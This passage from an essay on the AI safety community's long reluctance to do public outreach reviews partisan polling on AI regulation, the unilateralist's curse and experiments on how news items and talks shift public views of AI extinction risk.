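Before 2023, people wrote less about the fear of polarization than about the other five reasons for keeping quiet. The community did distrust party politics. In 2007 Yudkowsky warned readers that people treat political arguments like soldiers, defending those on their own side whether or not they are any good, but he was giving advice about clear thinking. When Karnofsky worried in 2016 about premature regulation, he feared a backlash from AI researchers, not from a political party. Cotton-Barratt's example of abortion was closer to this fear, but he was explaining how large a movement can grow. Kahan's work on vaccines already existed, but it wasn't about AI.

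Detailed versions of this argument came later. In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the policy writer Anton Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thought that advocates, discouraged by their lack of political success, now wanted to pressure politicians by organizing the public, and he warned that they would not be able to control the movement they started. He gave further reasons in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He thinks the community's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. A movement might also adopt popular demands, such as stopping the construction of data centres, and drop its concern about extinction. He would rather rely on experts who talk to officials.

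*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a left-right split would mean "a lot of trouble" but is almost inevitably happening. It suggests ways to interest conservatives, but the writer refuses to pretend to be one and still wants a movement for everyone.

Some people may have privately feared before 2023 that AI risk would become a partisan issue. But this fear probably explains the objections to campaigning since ChatGPT better than it explains the lack of public outreach in the 2010s.

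### How far voters have divided

Tech Brew (2025) reported that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, Democrats' concern had risen and Republicans' had fallen, leaving the two groups level, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

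Poll results since then depend heavily on the question. When pollsters asked people to choose between caution and innovation, the parties differed by only 6 points among voters in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) and 7 points among likely voters in *Trump and AI* (2026).

Partisan gaps on questions about regulation ranged from 12 to 19 points, with majorities in favour on both sides. The Miami Herald covered a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Other figures come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, and from a University of Southern California survey described in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet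 商傳媒 (2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which asked how serious the risks are, found the widest gap in the table, at 24 points.

| Question | Poll | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51 | – | 50 |
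| Protecting the public interest comes first | Fox News, May 2026, voters | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| Support a "formal review process" for AI models | AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 76 | 63 | 64 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74 | 56 | 61 |
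| Government does too little to regulate AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026, 2,980 adults | 86 | 72 | 68 |
| Support stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, October 2026, registered voters | 80 | – | 61 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 45 | 29 |

Pollsters can also make agreement look stronger than it is. The advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Republican voters how the government should treat risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41 per cent chose government approval before release, and 9 per cent chose "neither". Anyone who wanted a lighter rule could only choose "neither".

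Much of the division is about Trump. In the September poll of likely voters, Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on safety but 36 points apart on approval of Trump's handling of AI policy, with 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approving. Another 42 per cent of Republicans were not sure. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. If people's answers partly reflect who is president, the parties could switch again under a Democratic president.

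People's feelings about AI seem to depend more on how often they use it than on their party. Navigator Research found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 26 per cent of frequent users and 58 per cent of people who rarely or never used it. Distrust of technology companies crosses party lines. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71 per cent of Americans, including most Republicans, did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest. People who distrusted the companies in this way were more likely to want regulation.

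The parties disagree much more about working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In an earlier Gallup survey, 58 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans favoured developing AI with a broad group of allies. The wording of the trade-off matters here too. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether to slow AI development if it meant falling behind, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters especially wanted to keep the lead.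 A global agreement to stop building superintelligence would need support on this point.

### What the politicians did

Politicians have divided more sharply than voters, though not always by party. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

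Republicans then split over whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part, on an amendment from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. There was less agreement than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Trump tried again in December with an executive order against state AI laws. Republican governors and legislators resisted. Politico (2026) reported that Florida governor Ron DeSantis unsuccessfully promoted an AI "bill of rights" and that the White House told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not believe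 that having no regulation was best.

The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, however, have both called for federal action. Trump has also moved slightly in that direction. In June 2026 he asked companies to submit their models for voluntary security reviews, and in the autumn he said that several had agreed to independent audits, with no stated penalty for backing out. By October, Congress had passed no law regulating AI, so no roll-call vote on a major safety law had shown how far the parties would divide.

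Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI yet. In mid-September 2026, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, offer a likely explanation for the contradiction. In their poll of 2,140 adults, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue.

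Campaign money hasn't settled whether AI will become a partisan issue either. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums, opposes strict regulation, and its backers include venture capitalists and AI executives. According to Transformer, it had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed $140 million. It was set up to back candidates of both parties, so its money has divided politicians more by their attitude to the industry than by party. In *The Flood*, Leicht hopes that political money can help keep the coming fights over AI laws from becoming partisan, but he notes that heavy spending by the industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI at all.

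### Whether quiet could have prevented it

The old argument did not separate whether AI risk would become partisan from whether staying quiet would prevent that. Biden's order is the best evidence on the second question. Before he signed it, advocates had mostly followed the quiet approach, taking technical proposals to receptive officials. Some of those proposals became policy, which Republicans then opposed as Biden's, although no mass movement had asked for it. Access to one administration can make a cause look partisan even when the public knows little about it.

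That opposition has not been total. In 2025 Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, introduced a bill with Democratic support to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. But working through officials also carries a risk, because they change every few years, and a community that has focused on one party's appointees may have few allies among their successors.

The community could not have kept AI out of politics for long either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Among Democrats, 69 per cent supported limits on data centres, compared with 43 per cent of Republicans, a wider gap than on AI regulation itself. People could worry about their jobs or electricity bills without having read Bostrom. Even long-established technologies can become more partisan. After the Covid-19 pandemic, conservatives became more negative about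 flu and measles vaccines, which had been around for decades.

The community's silence might have helped by giving voters fewer partisan signals to react to, and AI risk did not become a party issue between 2014 and 2022. But almost nobody was voting on it in those years, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the silence from that of the public's lack of interest.

Campaigners have more control over who speaks and what else those speakers say. In the vaccine experiments, people with opposing values still gave great weight to health experts, and they agreed when they had the same impression of what the experts believed. A campaign that includes well-known conservatives and liberals might therefore avoid some of the division. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* goes further, recommending that advocates take the political positions their aim requires but keep their views on immigration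 or the Middle East to themselves, because each one loses them allies. This is advice on how to speak publicly, so someone can accept the whole climate analogy and still reject the quiet approach.

The polls partly support Leicht, since they show a broad majority for regulation that a clumsy movement could damage. They give less support to his preference for working through experts, because that majority has not yet produced a federal law. Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape what it passes.

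## How the preference for quiet was passed on, and what it left undone

Newcomers to AI safety could rely on advice instead of weighing all these fears themselves. They could ask someone more experienced whether to write a popular book or start a campaign, and hear that it would probably do more harm than good. Few people wrote these conversations down. Most surviving accounts come from people who wanted more outreach, so they may overstate how firm the discouragement was.

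### Advice and money

In August 2017 the blogger Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether work on AI safety should include public outreach, and summarized the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. Most people in the field thought that only research was useful for now and that even outreach to elites should wait, a stricter position than the quiet approach, which favoured talking to officials. They argued that campaigners would have little to ask for, because nobody yet knew how to program a safe AI, and that regulation might restrict ethical developers while others went ahead. They compared working on AI safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff still doubted that careful, friendly outreach would divide people. But the replies made him more cautious, even though nobody had forbidden outreach.

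Volunteers had similar experiences. In the LessWrong thread *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), the organizer of a volunteer team that built the website AI Safety Info wrote that the community had many thinkers and few "do-ers", and that the thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged the others from broad outreach. An organizer of the 2022 contest for persuasive paragraphs about AI risk recalled that many LessWrong readers had found it too political. The organizer thought their objections were fair on a forum meant for research, but said they had "a chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy.

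The careers service 80,000 Hours gave the same caution as general advice. Its *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* suggests that AI policy may be the riskiest field it recommends, because success is hard to measure and the field has no established reputation to protect it. It warns that novices who learn of a dangerous technology may rush to raise public awareness and so alert people who would misuse it. The version revised after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 doesn't tell readers to avoid the public, and it says that worrying too much about reputation is also a mistake. It adds that cautious people, who need the advice least, are the most likely to take it to heart. If so, the advice mostly silenced careful speakers and left public discussion to people who hadn't sought it, such as Musk.

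Donors could discourage outreach by funding other things, as in Karnofsky's 2016 list of hoped-for grants. Darren McKee, a policy analyst and podcaster, argued in 2023 that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million, years earlier, on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks. That would have been a thirtieth of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Not all donors were opposed, though. McKee was by then finishing a popular book of that kind with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, according to *Seeking input to AI safety book for non-technical audience*.

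### Friends at the companies

Many people in the community also had friends who were building AI. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, imagines oil companies and environmentalists as one happy community that goes to the same parties, until Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who heard that a friend was going to make AI more powerful tended to get excited about the project.

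Readers often asked Alexander why the movement did not fight the companies. He answered that shaming them would mainly hurt the companies that responded to it, which were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff resigned, less careful companies such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and conceded that a thirty-year delay might give alignment research time to succeed.

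Alexander then described the relationship as an alliance and asked whether the community should betray it. The companies paid for good safety research and let the researchers use their latest models. Most other AI researchers, including students and academics, were neutral or friendly towards safety. If the community tried to stop their work, they might come to see the community as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Hassabis sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down when it got close to superintelligence. Alexander called the argument for betrayal "pretty slim", because it would damage the closest companies most and give up these advantages.

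Others made the same point more bluntly. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She also cites Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading labs. People sometimes called such pressure "defecting", the game theory term for exploiting a partner who cooperates.

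Grace thought "defection" was the wrong word. She argued that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that the risk is serious, so someone who pushes for caution is on their side. They also have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it strange to call it cooperation when one party was afraid to state its interests and the other went ahead and built the dangerous machine. If the worry is that companies might retaliate, she thought people should say "we might get punished", which doesn't imply that speaking up is dishonourable. She compared the talk of defection to calling every meeting with friends "cheating on my partner", which gives the partner a reason to be hurt by something innocent. And even if a campaign by the AI safety community would be a betrayal, most people don't belong to that community and could campaign without betraying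 anyone.

Her reply answers the moral charge but not Alexander's practical worry, since researchers really could lose jobs and access to models. Her last point makes that worry a reason to tell the public, because if insiders risk too much by speaking, somebody has to inform the outsiders who can speak. The betrayal argument also never applied to most outreach. Rob Miles could explain alignment on YouTube without attacking anybody, and in 2023 the heads of the companies themselves signed a public statement about extinction, though it contained no specific demands of them.

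Grace agreed with a LessWrong user called lc that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on trying to slow AI down. People around her tended to answer "of course not" and then avoid the subject, although many of them had spent years on the ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligence. She suspected that some had motives they seldom defended openly, such as hoping that safe AGI would arrive in time to save their own lives, not wanting to sound like Luddites, or immediately associating the idea with sabotage and terrorism. She stressed that she had only a "one-person window" on a large community. But when she argued about it in person, people moved towards her view, so the taboo may have lasted partly because so few people had the argument. The taboo also made outreach harder to justify, because slowing down is one of the simplest things to ask the public to support.

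### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave a more formal reason not to act alone. Suppose several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take a step that affects all the others. Each estimates the step's value, some too high and some too low. If they all follow their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the group, and harmful steps happen too often. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the finding is too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

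The effect is large even in small groups. Suppose a step is truly worth −1, and each person's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts only if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that *N* people all hold back is 0.84 to the power *N*. For ten people this is about 0.18, so at least one of them acts 82 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is roughly even.

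If the ten voted instead, a majority would wrongly approve the step only about once in 500 times. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position discuss the decision, defer to a majority, or act only if the step looks clearly beneficial.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives real examples that include a magazine that published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but no public warning about AI. 80,000 Hours explains the curse without applying it to publicity about AI. The clearest application is in the replies to McKee, who announced a book in the 2022 LessWrong post *I'm working on a book about the threat of AGI/ASI*. One commenter suggested that the book might mention the curse and warn that poor work damages the field's credibility. Another reminded McKee to trust the median opinion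 rather than the most optimistic one. A third did not see how a general audience could help, while others offered to edit drafts. The replies were advice, and McKee kept writing. There seems to be no published case of an organization using the curse to set a policy on public outreach.

The model also fits outreach badly. One person can give away a secret, but a single book rarely decides what the public thinks. People who live in the same few cities and read the same forums are unlikely to make independent errors, so ten of them may be wrong together, and a vote won't help much. Musk and Hawking also would not have deferred to LessWrong.

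Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. If a project is truly worth +1 but needs the approval of all ten people, at least one will wrongly object 82 per cent of the time. The situation of newcomers who gave up after one discouraging reply from a senior person was closer to this than to the scientists' leak.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history fits awkwardly with their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successes may be easier to remember than failures. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, took up their concession about history. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their rule could do harm in a group that is already too reluctant to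 act alone. The AI safety community may have been such a group, at least when it came to talking to the public.

### Why voters seemed not to matter

Some people saw no point in outreach because they expected AI to advance too suddenly for voters to have any say. Several commenters on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* remembered this view. One wrote that people in the early 2000s believed insight mattered far more than resources, and usually imagined "some bright guy building AI in his basement". In this scenario, no inspector would find the project, and the program would quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, a process the community called "foom".

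Another commenter said that this belief might have played a role but wasn't central, and that in recent years it was no longer clear that most people held it. By 2020 OpenAI was training its models on a supercomputer built by Microsoft, which is much easier to regulate than a project in someone's basement. The case for ignoring the public had weakened, but few people reconsidered it before ChatGPT.

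Others thought voters would not care. One participant pointed out that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person than AGI, with no sign that this would change suddenly. Grace, however, had found strangers easy to talk to about AI risk. A make-up artist gave her a long rant about it, and a taxi driver in Santiago had the popular book *Homo Deus* open on the front seat. She and the participant could both have been right, because people who worry about AI when somebody brings it up may still vote on the economy or health care.

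*Expanding communication about AGI*, an entry for a 2022 prize run by Open Philanthropy, argues against delaying outreach until researchers had good policies to propose. It says that large reforms would be very difficult if only a few thousand people cared about the risk and rich companies opposed the reforms, and that outreach might become harder later because people who wanted AI to go faster could reach the public first.

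### The argument about preparation

The 2023 thread began with a question from Ras1513, who had read LessWrong for at least ten years but had mostly watched its debates about AI without taking part. Ras1513 asked why the community had nothing ready when interest came: no media training, no explanations for different levels of education, no contacts in politics, not even slogans. Ras1513 did not blame the community for its technical research or its work with experts, and was not asking why it had stayed out of the news before anyone was interested. But Ras1513 thought twenty years had been long enough to train a generation of people for key policy jobs, as the Federalist Society had done for conservative lawyers in the United States.

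The organizer of AI Safety Info agreed that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". Judging by the career it describes, another reply came from Rohin Shah, who had joined DeepMind in 2020. He had expected the subject to become mainstream and the quality of debate to fall. Since he didn't think he could improve the public debate much, he had chosen to advise people who made important decisions, and he thought that had gone well. But the speed of the change surprised him, and he wished the community had had more "huge asks" ready.

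A former junior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute gave the most concrete example of a missed chance. Around 2019, the researcher expected a feud between people who worked on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias, and people who worked on AI safety, and thought it might escalate sharply once AI became a mainstream worry. The researcher proposed a modest remedy, in which each side would attend the other's conferences and write papers in the other's terms. The institute discussed the idea, but nobody had time to carry it out. A project to test public messages about existential risk failed for the same reason. The researcher estimated that dozens of subjects each deserved their own organization but got about a fifth of one junior person's working week.

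Even with hindsight, this researcher did not think the institute had chosen badly. Toby Ord, a senior colleague, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations went on to read. Another commenter questioned whether Shah could have done better than to write his alignment newsletter and join DeepMind, Miles than to start his channel, or Kelsey Piper than to write for Vox. This commenter thought it would have made little sense to turn computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people into a media team whose plan would go out of date every couple of years. Ras1513 agreed about the researchers.

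These are good answers, but Ord's book, Miles's videos and Piper's articles were all aimed at the public, so by the defenders' own account some of the best uses of scarce people were outreach. The community had also partly caused the shortage by recruiting mainly for mathematics and programming, and a funder could have hired writers without taking any researchers away from their work.

Several people objected that the complaint relied on hindsight, because the community might have prepared for many futures that never came. Ras1513 accepted this and added a note to the top of the post. The objection is fair for the more elaborate plans, but weaker for simple preparations that would have been useful in almost any future, such as a few readable books or a list of demands. The community also took pride in preparing for events that might never happen. The objection doesn't apply to Alexander's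 August 2022 essay, which he wrote before ChatGPT. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they would guess that someone else was handling it, or that it might be secret.

One commenter rejected the premise, arguing that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, obviously because of twenty years of groundwork. Newspapers had published many sympathetic articles, famous scientists had signed statements, and the British government was paying for safety research. In the commenter's view, only people who agreed with Yudkowsky that the world needed strict treaties could call this an utter failure.

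Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had prepared for a surge of interest. He decided in 2022 that one was coming, partly because he met well-connected people at a rich person's party who were becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work to write introductions to the subject, and held one finished paper for months to release it after OpenAI's GPT-4. Even so, he was still rewriting his overview of catastrophic risks after April 2023, when the subject was already in the news. His example suggests that a small group could do a good deal with a year's warning, much less than the ten or fifteen years Ras1513 had in mind.

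Finding allies takes longer than writing a paper, and hardly anyone had started to build the coalition Alexander had suggested, which would include trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who distrusted technology and campaigners against biased algorithms. A later report by the research group Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, found that most AI safety advocacy was still slow, led by experts and "disconnected from broader public energy".

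## What surveys and experiments show about public messages on AI risk

The Future of Humanity Institute never found time to test public messages about existential risk, but in June 2018 one of its research groups, the Center for the Governance of AI, had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) published the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. Among those they thanked for comments was Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when it stopped trying to reach general audiences.

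### What Americans thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, whereas the AI researchers in Grace's 2016 survey gave a stricter version a 50 per cent chance by 2061. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34 per cent of respondents expected such machines to harm humanity in the long run, and 26 per cent expected them to do good. The 34 per cent included the 12 per cent of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

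While newspapers were illustrating the idea with robots from *Terminator*, about one American in eight already thought it the most likely result. Without hearing a talk, respondents had also accepted two of the steps that Muehlhauser thought were so hard to explain, that machines might soon outdo people and that this might go badly.

Respondents may not have meant much by their answers about AI. Zhang and Dafoe also listed 15 global dangers, such as food crises and cyber attacks, and asked how likely each was to do serious harm to at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years. The average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen, and people who expect that many disasters will readily agree to one more. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, respondents gave AI a 45 per cent chance of doing such harm, tied with synthetic biology for the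 lowest on the list, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower for impact.

These answers should have weakened the fear that ordinary people would find the claim absurd. They fit quite well with another of the community's guesses, that voters would politely agree but give the issue little thought.

### Before and after a news item

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for public awareness, ran the first experiments with actual news stories. It started these experiments in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, with ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video. Before and after, participants listed the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that 40 per cent of participants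 moved AI up their list or added it, and that the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. One of the most effective items was a CNN clip billed as a warning from Stephen Hawking. A reader pointed out that most of it was an interview with James Barrat, whose book launch MIRI had hosted in 2013 without getting a major press story.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, including Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, which called for shutting down advanced AI development altogether. The Observatory also asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how concerned they were and how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause.

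| News item | Moved AI up the list (%) | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern | Rise in likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 48 | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| *The Economist* | 52 | 8 | 1.5 | – |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 | – |
| Fox News video | 30 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
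| Fox News article | 30 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The bluntest item raised the estimates most, the opposite of what supporters of the quiet approach would have expected. But a percentage from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences between items could be due to chance. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since only 55 to 62 per cent of the Fox News groups trusted the channel, compared with over 80 per cent for the others. That is plausible, but the evidence from seven small groups is too weak to establish it.

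The method has other weaknesses. There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes can guess which way the researchers hope they will move. The first column counts only the people who moved AI up, so even random changes of mind would look like success. The average estimates don't have that flaw, and they rose for every item. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The commenter Peter Wildeford warned that its users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory did not check later whether the effects lasted.

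Support for a pause rose as well. The Existential Risk Observatory asked whether AI companies should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The share answering "yes" rose from 24 to 39 per cent. The share supporting a government ban if the companies didn't stop quickly rose from 22 to 35 per cent. Both gains are large for a few minutes' reading, though most participants still didn't say yes to either question.

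All of these items presented only one side of the case. Grace's project AI Impacts gave about 570 people written arguments for AI risk, some with counterarguments. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who also read the counterarguments lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3 per cent on average. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also significantly changed the result. Since anyone who follows a public debate will hear the other side, these results are probably closer than the Observatory's figures to what a long campaign could expect from argument alone, though a film or a celebrity might have more effect.

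### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave the kind of general talk that MIRI had dismissed in 2013. About 180 people came to hear him discuss his book with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

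The mean answer rose by only 6 points. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands. Three in five didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results, and one of them was also the speaker. Still, an hour was enough to shift the views of most newcomers, who on Muehlhauser's theory had the greatest inferential distance to cross. Muehlhauser had been looking for donors and researchers, though, and Kestin and Soares did not ask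 whether anyone planned to become one.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a study in which AI experts read short texts on AI safety and liked an extract by Stuart Russell best. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. This is to be expected, since experienced engineers have more settled opinions than members of the public. Persuading one professor might matter more than persuading many ordinary readers, but the quiet approach did begin with the audience that short explanations seem to persuade least.

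### Whether warnings make people want military AI

Three studies are relevant to the fear that publicity about powerful AI would create demand for it. The oldest is an experiment in the 2018 survey, in which Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy American investment to stay ahead, the second quoted Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning and added a plea from Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone.

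The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that people who read an article about Musk's warning of dangerous AI agreed less that the United States should invest more in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe put the fall at 27 per cent in that chapter but call it slight in their summary. The nationalist article and the Hawking article had no clear effect. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already heard that a race was starting, so the experiment can't show the effect of that news by itself.

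Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that, in a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked about a scenario in which another country was building them. This fits Grace's game, in which the belief that a rival is building matters more than the size of the danger. A campaigner who warns that AI is dangerous may cancel out that warning by adding that China is close behind.

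After seeing the Observatory's news items, participants were no more likely to support military involvement in developing AI, according to Otto, who gives no figures. By October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Ortutay and Sanders report. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

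None of the participants in these studies were asked about a government project to build AGI, like the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024. They were also members of the public. The early fear about outreach was mostly about how generals and ministers would react, and nobody has run an experiment on that group.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Some researchers who study bias and other present harms objected to extinction warnings because they thought the public would stop caring about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.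 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

Hoes and Gilardi found that the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and disappeared in the larger third experiment, so any distraction from present harms must be small.

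This addresses a claim about what people worry about, but critics often make a different claim, about what politicians do. Ursula von der Leyen could repeat the extinction warning and then weaken the AI Act even if every voter in Europe still cared about biased software. Legislatures have limited time, so work on one risk can displace work on another even if the public worries about both.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, worked with partners on *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Each person judged 15 sets. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs ranked first, followed by children.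 Extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Seismic and its partners conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already recognize and then link them to rules that would also guard against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They suggest psychological reasons for the result, such as people avoiding reminders of death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

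Their ranking is good evidence of which of these messages people prefer, but it is a limited guide to campaigning. A forced choice always puts something last, even if every message helps, and there was no control group that saw no message. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and a single odd line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. A voter moved by a message about jobs may also ask for protection from layoffs, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

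### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

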